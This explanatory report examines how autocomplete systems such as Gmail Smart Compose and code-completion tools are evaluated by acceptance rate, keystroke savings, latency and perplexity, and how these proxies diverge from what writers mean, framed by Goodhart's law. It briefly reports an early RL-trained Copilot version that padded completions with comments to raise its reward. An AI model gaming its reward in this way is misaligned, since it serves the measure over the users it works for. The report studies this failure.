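# Acceptance rate and keystroke savings as objectives for email and keyboard autocomplete

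## How autocomplete works and how it is judged

Autocomplete suggests the next characters, words or phrase while a person types, so that one tap or keypress can replace many. Phones usually show the suggestions in a row above the keyboard, and Gmail shows them as grey text ahead of the cursor. Both use a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train the model on text that people have already written, then judge the product by how often people accept its suggestions, how many keystrokes they save and how fast the suggestions appear. Each of these measures is a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for the actual goal. That goal is presumably to help people say what they mean with less effort, but none of the measures directly shows whether people said what they meant.

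### From keystroke to suggestion

Smart Compose is a Gmail feature that suggests text as a person types. For example, when someone ending an email with the subject line "Meet" has typed "Look f", it offers "orward to seeing you" in grey text. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), written by the team that built the feature, includes this example and describes how the system produces its suggestions.

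Each keystroke sends a new request to a Google server, containing the text so far (the prefix), the subject line, the previous email if this one is a reply, the date and time, and the writer's locale. The model turns every word of the subject and the previous email into a list of numbers, averages those lists, and attaches the averages to each word of the prefix. Averaging discards word order, but even this crude summary can still change the suggestion. The model completes "I will work on T" with "uesday" if the previous email was "Tuesday is great!" and with "hursday" if it was "Thursday is great!".

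In the example, the model has the word "Look" and the first letter of the next word, so it limits that word to those that begin with "f". To produce a whole phrase, it uses beam search, because there are far too many possible phrases to score them all. Beam search keeps a few of the best partial phrases, extends each with its most likely next words, keeps only the best results, and repeats until a candidate reaches the end of the sentence or a length limit.

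In an example with invented figures, beam search keeps two candidates at each step. The model gives "forward" a probability of 0.9 and "for" 0.08, so the search keeps both. "Forward to" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, far higher than any phrase that begins with the word "for". At the next step, "forward to seeing" has 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18 and "forward to hearing" has 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036. "Forward to seeing you" ends with 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. The search can miss the best phrase, though apparently not often. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which describes Google's earlier system for suggesting whole email replies, compared beam search with scoring every reply in a fixed set. Beam search found the same best reply 93% of the time with 16 candidates and 99% of the time with 128.

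Raw probability is a poor score for phrases because each added word multiplies it by another number below one. Smart Compose therefore uses the logarithm of the probability, adjusted for length. The simplest adjustment is to divide by the number of words, which gives the four words here a confidence score of ln(0.09) / 4 = −0.60, corresponding to a typical probability of about 0.55 per word. Gmail shows only the top candidate, and only if its score passes a confidence threshold. This suggestion would appear in grey text if the threshold were −0.7, but not if it were −0.5.

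Where does the threshold come from? Chen and colleagues set it to reach a target coverage, which is the share of opportunities at which a suggestion appears:

coverage = suggestions shown / opportunities to show one

So the threshold determines how often the system shows suggestions. The system doesn't separately assess whether an interruption is worth the writer's time. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, regard this as the main weakness of the usual design, because reading a suggestion and deciding about it takes effort even when the suggestion is good.

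Smart Compose also blends its general model with a small one trained on the user's own sent mail. The general model alone might complete "Will this work for sm" with "all group", but for a member of the Smart Compose team, the blended model can suggest "artcompose". Chen and colleagues found that the model suggested "him" after a sentence about an investor and "her" after one about a nurse, so they filtered out every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

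### Likelihood and perplexity

The probabilities themselves come from training. Next-token likelihood is the probability a model gives to the token, a word or piece of a word, that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of that probability over a large body of text, in this case drawn from about 8 billion English emails. Developers then measure the same thing on text they kept out of training and report it as log perplexity:

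log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens and the context)

where N is the number of tokens. Suppose the writer of a test email followed "Look forward" with "to seeing you", and the model gave those three words 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 1.39 and 0.69. They add up to 2.30, and the average is 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity itself, 2.15, which means the model was about as unsure as if it had faced roughly two equally likely words at each step. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses this standard definition and illustrates it with a toy language of three colour words, each equally likely, whose perplexity is exactly 3. (Chen and colleagues print a formula that weights each logarithm by the model's own probability. That is the form of an entropy, not of log perplexity as the term is normally used.)

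Suppose the writer of the test email had continued with "to meeting you" instead, and the model had given "meeting" a probability of 0.05, with the probabilities of the other two words unchanged. Log perplexity would rise from 0.77 to 1.30. Either ending would suit most emails, but the calculation counts only the word the person typed as correct at each position.

The confidence score is calculated in almost the same way as log perplexity, but it averages over the words the model proposes rather than the words a person wrote. A high score therefore means that the phrase is common after this prefix in this sort of email. That is some evidence of what this writer wants, but it comes from other people's habits. Kannan and colleagues saw the effect in Smart Reply, where the raw output favoured common, unspecific replies such as "Yes!", and they added a penalty for replies that would fit a broad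 range of messages. *N-gram Language Models* cautions more generally that better perplexity usually goes with better performance on a task but does not guarantee it, so developers should check performance on the task itself.

### Acceptance rate, keystroke savings and latency

Checking on the task means watching people, or simulated people, use the suggestions. The commonest figure is the acceptance rate, also called click-through rate or picked rate:

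acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

In the "Look f" example, suppose the system showed the writer two suggestions. After "Look ", it showed "at this" for a fifth of a second, and the writer kept typing. After the "f", it showed "orward to seeing you", and the writer looked at it for about a second and pressed Tab. The writer accepted one of the two suggestions, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

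That figure depends heavily on the word "shown". Some of the clearest published counting rules come from code editors, where similar grey text completes computer programs. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), on Meta's assistant CodeCompose, gives an acceptance rate of 22%, counting only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the programmer had a chance to read them. Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues (2024), in *ChaI-TeA*, a benchmark for completing people's messages to chatbots, go the other way and divide by every step at which the system could have been of use. The email writer, who has done nothing different, now has three acceptance rates:

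| What counts as "shown" | Shown | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every keystroke, as an opportunity | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Every suggestion that appeared | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Suggestions on screen for 750 ms or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The same spread appears in real data. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020) reports that a Microsoft code-completion tool had a coverage of 9.2% and that users accepted 10% of the completions displayed. Multiplying the two figures gives an acceptance rate of 0.9% of all opportunities. The paper also acknowledges that people are unlikely to stop after every keystroke to examine the suggestions, so a completion can be displayed without being read. Comparing acceptance rates between products therefore requires knowing how each rate was counted.

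The choice can also reverse a design decision. When Goren and colleagues let their system make suggestions in the middle of words as well as between them, acceptance per step fell by about 60% while the share of typing saved rose by about 3%. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would switch the mid-word suggestions off, and one who watched only typing saved would leave them on. (Goren and colleagues switched them off, partly because of the computing cost.)

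*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls the ordinary acceptance rate misleading because users can delete or heavily rewrite the suggestions they accept. It introduces a "strong acceptance rate" that counts a suggestion only if the user then changed less than half of it. By that measure, users accepted 49.1% of suggestions. A plain acceptance rate for email likewise records only that the user pressed Tab, not what happened to the text afterwards.

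Keystroke savings do register some of what happens afterwards. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, give the usual form:

keystroke savings = 1 − (keystrokes and selections made / characters in the finished text)

"Look forward to seeing you" has 26 characters, counting spaces. The writer typed six and pressed Tab once, so the saving is 1 − 7/26, or 73%. Suppose instead that the writer accepted the suggestion, then deleted the ten characters of "seeing you" and typed "hearing from you". The finished text has 32 characters and took 6 + 1 + 10 + 16 = 33 actions. The saving is now −3%, but the plain acceptance rate is unchanged. If the writer had left the wrong phrase in, the saving would have remained 73%.

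Definitions vary here too, though less. Goren and colleagues subtract the number of acceptances from the number of accepted characters and divide by the length of the text minus one, so completing a whole message with one acceptance scores 100%. For the sentence above, their formula gives (20 − 1) / (26 − 1) = 76%.

Latency is the delay between a keystroke and the suggestion it brings up:

latency = time the suggestion appears − time of the keystroke

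Average latency can mislead. Suppose the six requests behind "Look f" took 40, 40, 50, 50, 60 and 300 milliseconds. The mean is 90 milliseconds, under the 100 that *Smart Compose*, Google's announcement of the feature, gives as the point below which users notice no delay (Wu, 2018). But the slowest request was the one for "f", the only one with a useful answer. If the writer presses "o" 200 milliseconds after "f", that answer arrives after the prefix has changed. Engineers therefore tend to limit the slowest response times, as Chen and colleagues do with a ceiling on the 90th percentile.

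Latency also affects the other measures. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), also about CodeCompose, explains that the editor dismisses a suggestion at the next keystroke, so a slower model shows fewer suggestions. Latency can also rule out a model. Wu reports that one design predicted well but was orders of magnitude too slow, and Google shipped a faster model that predicted slightly worse.

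### From communication aids to Gmail

Counting keystrokes first made sense for people who find each one slow or difficult. Prediction in typing software began as help for people with motor impairments and for poor typists, as Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) recount in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*. *Methods to integrate a language model with semantic information* (2008), written for that field, already treats the keystroke saving rate as the classic measure. Cliff Kushler, who had worked on aids for people who cannot speak, helped bring prediction to phones by co-founding Tegic, the company behind T9. T9 let people write on a phone's number pad by matching a sequence of ambiguous keys against a large word list and offering the most frequent match first. In *AAC Using a Reduced Keyboard*, Kushler (1998) noted that Tegic had licensed T9 for phones and pagers but still called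 communication aids its "most compelling application". Touchscreen keyboards then made word prediction ordinary, and Google extended it to email. By 2016 Smart Reply, which offers complete short replies at a tap, was assisting with 10% of the replies people sent from the mobile version of Inbox, a Google email app. Smart Compose, released in 2018, used the same technology to complete sentences as people type them. Keystrokes were still counted, although each one now takes most users much less time. Cai and colleagues measured gaps of about 3.5 to 5 seconds between keystrokes for a man with the paralysing disease ALS who types by eye movement, against about half a second for people tapping on a touchscreen.

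### Bars, grey text, words and phrases

The suggestion bar of a phone keyboard usually holds three candidates and is nearly always full. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) describes how the bar on Google's phone keyboard offers completions while the user is partway through a word and predictions of the next word after a space. An inline suggestion, as in Gmail, is a single continuation in grey text at the cursor, and its coverage is deliberately limited to cases where the model is confident. This difference in coverage is another reason not to compare their acceptance rates directly.

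How suggestions are displayed may also affect what people write. Arnold and colleagues point out that new content on a screen captures attention, so grey text that appears suddenly may draw the eye more than a bar that is always there. An irrelevant suggestion can interfere with what the writer is holding in mind, and a relevant one may replace the word the writer was about to produce.

The longer a suggestion is, the more the writer commits to by accepting it. Accepting a single word commits the writer to one choice. Accepting "orward to seeing you" after typing "f" completes a fairly predictable word, but also commits the writer to saying that the two people will meet. Smart Reply suggests the whole message. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) explains that the system first estimates whether the user is likely to send a short reply, then typically offers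 three options, and if two of them say yes, it makes sure the third says no. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of mobile email, cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared whole-message suggestions with sentence suggestions. People given whole messages acted as editors and finished sooner, while those given sentences felt a greater sense of agency and produced more original content.

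### What the writer wanted

It remains open whether a suggestion should match the words the writer would have typed unaided or the words they would endorse on reflection. The two can easily differ. Someone who was going to write "Look forward to catching up" accepts "seeing you" instead, rereads the sentence and is happy with it, so the suggestion changed their words to ones they endorse. Someone else accepts "seeing you" at the end of an email arranging a phone call and sends it without noticing. They would neither have typed those words unaided nor endorsed them on reflection. The log records both cases the same way, as one suggestion shown and one accepted.

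A suggestion can also be close to the wording a user intends and still have the wrong meaning. In describing their system for people with motor impairments, Cai and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "I saw him play in the bedroom" and gets "I saw him play in the backyard", which has six of the seven words right.

Writers may not yet have chosen their own words when a suggestion appears. Arnold and colleagues cite research on the writing process according to which people choose words as they write, not beforehand. They also cite a theory of communication in which word choice depends on both the effect a speaker expects the words to have and the effort of producing them. A suggestion reduces that effort for one particular phrase. On that theory, a writer who accepts the easier phrase has not made a mistake, but the acceptance does not show that they would have chosen it if every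 alternative had been equally easy to produce. One would want to know that before treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of good suggestions.

The endorsed words are no easier to observe. Goren and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept wording they were not thinking of, but their test counts such suggestions as misses. They tried using the language model Claude 3 Sonnet to judge which near-matches a user would accept, but found the task very hard and went back to counting only exact matches.

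Researchers have dealt with the writer's intention in several ways, and what they can find out depends on the method. Tests that replay old emails treat the text already written as the intention and score a suggestion by whether it matches the words that followed. The writer never saw the suggestion, so it could not have influenced them, but the test also cannot show whether they would have preferred it. Simulations assume an intention. The idealised user of Chitnis and colleagues starts with a complete target sentence and accepts a suggestion if and only if it matches the next part of that sentence. In a transcription study, participants copy sentences that the experimenter assigns, so accepting a different phrase is always an error, however tempting the phrase. In a composition study, people decide what to write, as when Arnold and colleagues asked for captions to photographs. Comparing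 captions written with and without suggestions can show whether wording shifts on average, but not what any one caption would otherwise have said. Live tests and usage logs cover real people writing for their own purposes, but the logs do not record those purposes. Privacy rules may also prevent researchers from reading the text, as with Smart Compose, whose engineers could not read the emails it learned from.

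## What the measures reward, worked out from their formulas

We can work out which suggestions would score well from the measures' definitions and a simplified model of the writer, without behavioral data. Suppose the system suggests the next n words, and each word is right with probability q if all the earlier ones were right. The writer accepts the suggestion only if all n words match what they were about to type. Each word is five characters long, including its space, and accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke.

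### The best length for a suggestion

Under these assumptions:

acceptance = qⁿ

expected net saving = qⁿ × (5n − 1)

The second formula holds because an accepted suggestion supplies 5n characters for one keypress and a rejected one saves nothing. Every added word lowers the chance of acceptance, so the acceptance rate is always highest for one-word suggestions. The expected saving can keep growing well beyond one word, because each added word also increases the number of keypresses saved if the suggestion is accepted.

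| Chance each word is right | Acceptance at one word | Keystrokes saved at one word | Length that saves most | Acceptance at that length | Keystrokes saved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 2 words | 25% | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.2 | 5 words | 33% | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 3.6 | 10 words | 35% | 17.1 |

Showing one word at a time would give the highest acceptance rate in all three cases. In the most predictable text, ten-word suggestions would save the most typing per suggestion, but people would reject about two in three of them. As q approaches 1, the acceptance rate at the length that saves the most typing approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

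In real text, some words are easier to predict than others. Adding a word to an n-word suggestion increases the expected keystroke savings only if the new word's probability, given the words before it, exceeds (5n − 1)/(5n + 4). That threshold is 44% for the second word, 64% for the third and 83% for the sixth. A system following this rule would tend to continue through a familiar phrase and stop just before a word that is hard to guess.

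Reducing latency favours short suggestions, because the model generates one word at a time. One of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested took about three times as long to produce suggestions of 11 to 15 words as those of up to five.

Some evidence from code completion suggests that optimising for acceptance favours short suggestions. In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used logs from GitHub's coding assistant Copilot to train a model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and checked which piece the model rated highest. Every piece was correct, so ideally the model would have rated the whole solution highest. When the model was given only the problem description, the highest-rated pieces ranged evenly from very short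 to complete. When it was also given the first line or more of the solution, the highest-rated piece fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. The model was trained only on suggestions Copilot had shown, which may have been short themselves, and this could account for some of the bias.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company built the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". GitHub began to optimise for accepted characters that stay in the code as well. An early version trained by reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward, then made completions too long by padding them with comments. Windsurf, which makes a code editor, reports an update that raised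 the number of characters per prediction by 54% on average while the acceptance rate stayed constant.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The ten-word result depends on treating each suggestion in isolation. In practice a system may be able to make a new suggestion after every word, so short suggestions can follow one another. Suppose it always suggests the same number of words, and makes a new suggestion after each acceptance and each word the writer types. At q = 0.9, ten-word suggestions then save 52% of keystrokes, one-word suggestions save 72%, and two-word suggestions do best, at 77%. A ten-word suggestion with only the last word wrong saves nothing, whereas two-word suggestions would have supplied the first eight words. At q = 0.5, one-word suggestions are best. So keystroke savings favour long suggestions most strongly where the system has few chances to make them, as in Gmail, which deliberately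 limits its coverage.

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026) cites research showing that picking a word from a phone's suggestion bar can take the equivalent of up to three ordinary keystrokes. Counting each acceptance as 3 keystrokes instead of 1 in the formula leaves all three best lengths unchanged. But it halves the saving from a one-word suggestion at q = 0.5, while reducing the saving from the ten-word suggestion at q = 0.9 by only 4%.

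Li and Feit built simulated typists that learn when suggestions are worth checking, and these typists rarely picked words of under five characters. When Li and Feit then ranked suggestions purely by word length, putting longer words first saved 17% of keystrokes, compared with 10% when shorter words came first, at nearly the same accuracy. The typists also picked suggestions nearly 50% more often when longer words came first. So acceptance rate favours suggesting fewer words, but apparently not shorter ones.

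Reading a suggestion takes effort too, and Chitnis and colleagues included a penalty for it in their system's reward. For a single suggestion, a fixed penalty affects whether to show it but not how long it should be. A penalty that grows with length favours shorter suggestions. At a tenth of a keystroke per character, it reduces the best length at q = 0.9 from ten words to eight. With repeated suggestions, a fixed penalty favours longer ones, because short suggestions incur it more often. A penalty of one keystroke per suggestion raises the best length at q = 0.9 from two words to three.

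The savings depend heavily on all-or-nothing acceptance. If the writer could keep the correct opening words and drop the rest without extra keystrokes, a ten-word suggestion at q = 0.9 would save about 28 keystrokes on average instead of 17. There would also be no best length, because a wrong ending would do no harm.

Writers may also accept phrases that differ from what they had in mind, as some simulations allow. If they accept half of the ten-word suggestions that don't match, acceptance rises from 35% to 67% and the average saving rises from 17 keystrokes to 33, even though the predictions are no better. Nearly half of the accepted phrases would then differ from what the writer was about to type.

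People sometimes prefer longer suggestions. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021) reports an experiment in which people wrote emails with lists of suggested phrases. In lists of three, each extra character raised a phrase's chance of selection by a relative 2%, whereas qⁿ falls with length. This may be because the writers had no fixed text for a phrase to match, so a longer phrase offered them more.

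### Why predictable text is generic

The measures also favour words that tell the reader little. Information theory puts a number on how much a word tells, called its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit of information, and one with probability 0.001 carries about 10. (Log perplexity is the average of this quantity per word, calculated with natural logarithms.) Ten consecutive words, each with probability 0.9, carry only 1.5 bits in total, so such a phrase may save 49 keystrokes but carries less than a sixth as much information as a single rare word. These probabilities are the model's, and a reader who knows the writer may have different expectations. Still, a word with probability 0.001 will almost never be the top candidate, so the writer will almost always have to type it.

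This narrowing happens when the system shows only the most likely candidate. Training for likelihood does not produce it by itself, because a model lowers its log perplexity by giving every continuation its true frequency, including the rare ones. Suppose 40% of writers follow "Look forward to" with "seeing you", and the other 60% divide evenly among twelve other endings. Even with a model that had learned these frequencies perfectly, Gmail would suggest "seeing you" every time and match 40% of the time. If the system instead chose endings at random in proportion to their frequency, it would offer all thirteen but match only 0.4² + 12 × 0.05² = 19% of the time, which would reduce both acceptances and keystroke savings.

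A better model may not help much with less predictable words. Chen and colleagues found that their models differed more clearly in log perplexity than in exact match, the share of shown suggestions identical to what the writer typed next. They suspected that the gains came mostly where the model was still unsure and Gmail was unlikely to show a suggestion.

*Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (Lee, 2022) shows how much keystroke savings depend on the kind of text. Lee simulated a writer who takes the top prediction with one key and uses the arrow key to reach lower-ranked ones. On 500 patent claims, which are highly formulaic, the best model saved 57% of keystrokes. On a short story about unicorns, no model saved more than 18%. Much of that gap arises because the models had trained only on patents. The story was also only 490 characters long.

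Lee also found that the largest model, which was among those with the lowest training loss, saved slightly fewer keystrokes than a model a thirteenth of its size (56.2% against 56.8%). A probable reason is that the loss ignores how many characters a word contains. Lee also suggests that the words the models failed to predict may be the salient ones in a patent, in which case the writer still has to type the words that distinguish the invention.

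### Raising the acceptance rate by showing less

A developer can also raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions. Suppose a system has 100 opportunities to show a suggestion, and each accepted suggestion saves ten keystrokes. The writer would accept with probability 60% in 20 of these cases, 30% in another 30, and 10% in the other 50. The last column of the table subtracts two keystrokes for every suggestion shown, to account for the effort of reading it.

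| Confidence threshold | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Keystrokes saved | Saved after reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (show everything) | 100 | 26 | 26% | 260 | 60 |
| Medium (hide the 10% cases) | 50 | 21 | 42% | 210 | 110 |
| High (show only the 60% cases) | 20 | 12 | 60% | 120 | 80 |

Acceptance rate is highest at the high threshold, while keystroke savings are greatest at the low threshold because that measure doesn't count the suggestions people read and reject. The medium threshold is best when the effort of reading suggestions is included.

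Mozannar and colleagues derive where the threshold ought to be. In their analysis, a system should hide a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below

(time to check it + delay) / (time to write the text by hand − time to edit the accepted suggestion)

In the example this is 2/10, or 20%, which selects the medium threshold. The rule is harder to apply to real people. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted only acceptance instead.

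They then tested that approach on past Copilot sessions, in which programmers had accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions shown. Their method could have hidden 52.9 of the 100, with 91.3% of the hidden ones being suggestions that programmers had rejected. The other 8.7% amount to 4.6 accepted suggestions. That leaves 17.9 accepted out of 47.1, so the acceptance rate rises to 38% while programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they had used. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, when it should remove 4.6 for every 100 originally shown.)

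A higher acceptance rate can still reflect a real improvement. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a new model for the code editor Cursor that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming programmers did the same amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones.

Jackson and colleagues explain the training method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. This simplified reward is the same for one word as for ten, so it would favour one-word suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

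Because the threshold has such a large effect, a fair comparison between models has to hold coverage constant. In their offline tests, Chen and colleagues set each model's threshold so that all the models made suggestions equally often.

### Scoring phrases of different lengths

The confidence score has a bias of its own. The simple length adjustment described earlier amounts to taking the nth root of a phrase's probability:

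score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A single word with probability 0.6 scores 0.6. Four words at 0.7 each score higher, at 0.7, although all four match only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. Choosing the four words is clearly wrong for acceptance but right for keystroke savings, since they save 4.6 keystrokes on average and the single word saves 2.4. But the score doesn't reliably track savings either. Ten words at 0.61 each would also score higher than the single word, despite matching less than 1% of the time and saving about a third of a keystroke on average.

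In a real example from Chitnis and colleagues, their model completed "finally, we have a third val" with "entine's day" at 33%, "ue" at 32% and "entine's" at 17%. The 33% is the square root of the probability that both words were right, which was only about 11%. "Valentine's day" therefore ranked narrowly ahead of "value", even though "value" was about three times as likely to be correct. Without the square root, "entine's day" could never have outranked "entine's".

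Longer candidates can also push shorter ones out of the list. In a simulation by Chitnis and colleagues, the target sentence was "i am great, how are you?" and the writer had typed "i am gr". The model's top five candidates were "ateful", "ateful for", "ateful to", "eat for" and "eat with". The correct completion, "eat", came sixth. Because of cases like this, allowing two-word suggestions saved fewer characters, even for an idealised system that knew the target sentence and never showed a wrong suggestion.

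### The case for automating stock phrases

Generic suggestions can still help writers. Stock phrases are tedious to type, and Chen and colleagues present Smart Compose as a way to reduce "repetitive idiomatic writing". Someone who types "Please let me know if you have any questions" several times a day probably doesn't want a fresher way to say it. Low surprisal can even be a reason to automate a phrase. If the words give the reader almost no information, a machine can supply them with little risk to the message, and the writer can concentrate on the words that matter.

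*Learning Autocomplete Systems as a Communication Game* (2019) takes this division of labour further. Users typed only keywords, and the system filled in the rest of the sentence. Users judged its top suggestion to match the target sentence's meaning 80.6% of the time, which is impressive for such sparse input but still means that about one in five missed it.

The defence is convincing when the writer was going to use the stock phrase anyway. Consider a phrase that 90% of people would use at a certain point in an email. Using it conveys 0.15 bits to the reader. The other 10% would write something else, and any particular alternative conveys at least 3.3 bits, over twenty times as much. If the suggestion leads some of these people to use the stock phrase instead, acceptance rate and keystroke savings both go up, but the reader loses the more particular thing they would have said. How often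 this happens depends on people's behaviour and can't be worked out from the formulas.

### Which kind of proxy failure this is

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Mozannar and colleagues explicitly apply this to acceptance rate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, and more than one applies to autocomplete.

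Regressional failure, the mildest kind, occurs because choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. If a team tests twenty models and ships the one with the highest acceptance rate, part of that model's lead is probably luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The threshold example is closer to extremal failure, where a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Moving from the low threshold to the medium one raises both the acceptance rate and the saving left after subtracting the effort of reading suggestions, so a developer might reasonably take the rate as a guide. Moving to the high threshold raises the rate again but lowers the saving. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing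 the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The move to the high threshold does harm. The paper shows that the strong form can arise when the gap between measure and goal has a thick-tailed distribution, so that very large gaps are not that rare. When the gap is normally distributed, only a very weak form appears.

Changing what counts as "shown" is even simpler. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to changing students' grades without teaching them anything.

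The most serious problem with measuring a writer's intention is that suggestions can change what the writer types. Text typed without suggestions is good evidence of what the writer was going to say. Text typed or accepted after seeing a suggestion is weaker evidence, because the suggestion may have prompted it. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this kind of causal problem with a developer who uses wind speed measurements to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

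## Tests that replay text already written

Suggestions can't change what a writer says if they are tested on text the writer has already finished. The tester cuts an old message in two and gives the model only the first part. A suggestion counts as correct if it matches what the person wrote next. The method needs no participants, and a developer can reuse the same messages to compare any number of models.

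Developers score the results in two main ways. Exact match is the share of suggestions that were correct, with each suggestion judged separately. Simulated keystroke savings are calculated over a whole message, assuming a typist who accepts a suggestion whenever it matches the upcoming text and otherwise types one more character.

These scores can rank the same two systems differently. *Chat-Ghosting* (Mishra, Mandal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for completing chat messages, gives the example of a user typing "abcde". System A is correct only once, when it offers "cde" after "ab". System B is correct twice, offering "de" after "abc" and "e" after "abcd". The message can be cut in four places, so A is correct 25% of the time and B 50%. But the user types only two letters before A supplies the rest, and three before B does. B's second correct suggestion saves no typing, because a user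 who had accepted "de" would never see it.

### The Smart Compose emails

Chen and colleagues ran the best-documented replay test for Smart Compose in 2019, with models that are tiny by current standards. After cleaning, they had about 8 billion English messages and kept 20% for testing. The cleaning removed quoted and forwarded messages, greetings such as "Hi John", and closings such as "Best regards, Mary", and replaced rare words, personal names, phone numbers, and web and email addresses with special tokens.

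Greetings and closings are among the most predictable parts of an email, so removing them probably made the test harder than real use. Names and phone numbers are among the least predictable parts and are often the point of the message, but they were replaced with placeholders. The test therefore could not detect the mistake if a model suggested meeting Paul when the writer meant Priya.

Chen and colleagues compared their models at equal coverage but don't say what that coverage was. The scores measure only the suggestions a model was confident enough to show, not how predictable email is in general.

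The table gives the results for LSTM-2-1024, one of the smaller models. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of the words so far.

| Length of suggestion | Exact match | Average number of matched words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 84.63% | 0.85 |
| 2 words | 51.88% | 1.04 |
| 3 words | 40.25% | 1.21 |
| 5 words | 31.82% | 1.59 |

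The last column is this report's own calculation from Chen and colleagues' figures. It multiplies each suggestion length by its exact match, so a phrase with any word wrong gets no credit. One-word suggestions clearly have the best exact match, but five-word suggestions supply nearly twice as many words, even though two out of three are wrong. Real email thus shows the same conflict as the formulas for expected savings.

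The model proposed five words only where its confidence in all five was fairly high. A match rate of 31.82% over five words is equivalent to getting each word right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-word suggestions, so the longer phrases came from more predictable places. Making every suggestion five words long therefore wouldn't necessarily double Gmail's usefulness.

The high figure for single words probably has a different cause. Many of these suggestions would only have finished a word the writer had already begun, such as "uesday" after "T". Mishra and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar sudden drop between one word and two in their chat messages.

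The model's exact match was 66.99% over all lengths up to 15 words. If it did no better at any greater length than at two words, at least 46% of the suggestions must have been single words to produce that average. The average therefore largely measures how well the model predicts one word.

### Better predictions, but not a better score

Chen and colleagues also tested Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, which can look back at every earlier word.

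| Model | Log perplexity | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words | Overall exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-2-1024 | 3.26 | 84.63% | 51.88% | 40.25% | 31.82% | 66.99% |
| LSTM-2-2048 | 3.13 | 84.89% | 54.35% | 43.79% | 36.18% | 68.31% |
| Transformer-768-2048 | 3.08 | 83.93% | 51.97% | 43.37% | 41.10% | 66.94% |
| Transformer-1536-8192 | 2.90 | 85.33% | 53.14% | 47.87% | 43.92% | 67.73% |

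The largest Transformer had a substantially better log perplexity than the larger LSTM, 2.90 against 3.13. If the logarithms are natural, that is like choosing among 18 equally likely words instead of 23. But its overall exact match was slightly lower, at 67.73% against 68.31%.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the gap in likelihood mostly disappears. The gains may be mostly in places where Gmail would show no suggestion anyway. Also, most suggestions are short, and the models differ little on short ones.

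The overall score also hides the largest Transformer's advantage on five-word phrases, where it matched an average of 2.20 words per suggestion and the larger LSTM matched 1.81. Among the lengths the paper lists, the Transformer was behind only on two-word phrases, by about one percentage point. That deficit would be too small to explain the overall result if both models had proposed the same mix of lengths. So the Transformer either did badly at unlisted lengths or proposed long phrases more often. In the second case, its average fell because it attempted more of the difficult phrases, including those at which it was better.

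Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they extended Smart Compose to Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. They compared a separate model for each language with one model shared by all four. Both kinds of model split words into common pieces. The shared model had worse log perplexity in every language but slightly better exact match in three of them. In Portuguese, its log perplexity was 3.48, compared with 3.27 for the separate model, while its exact match was 72.65%, compared with 72.20%.

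### Choosing the faster model

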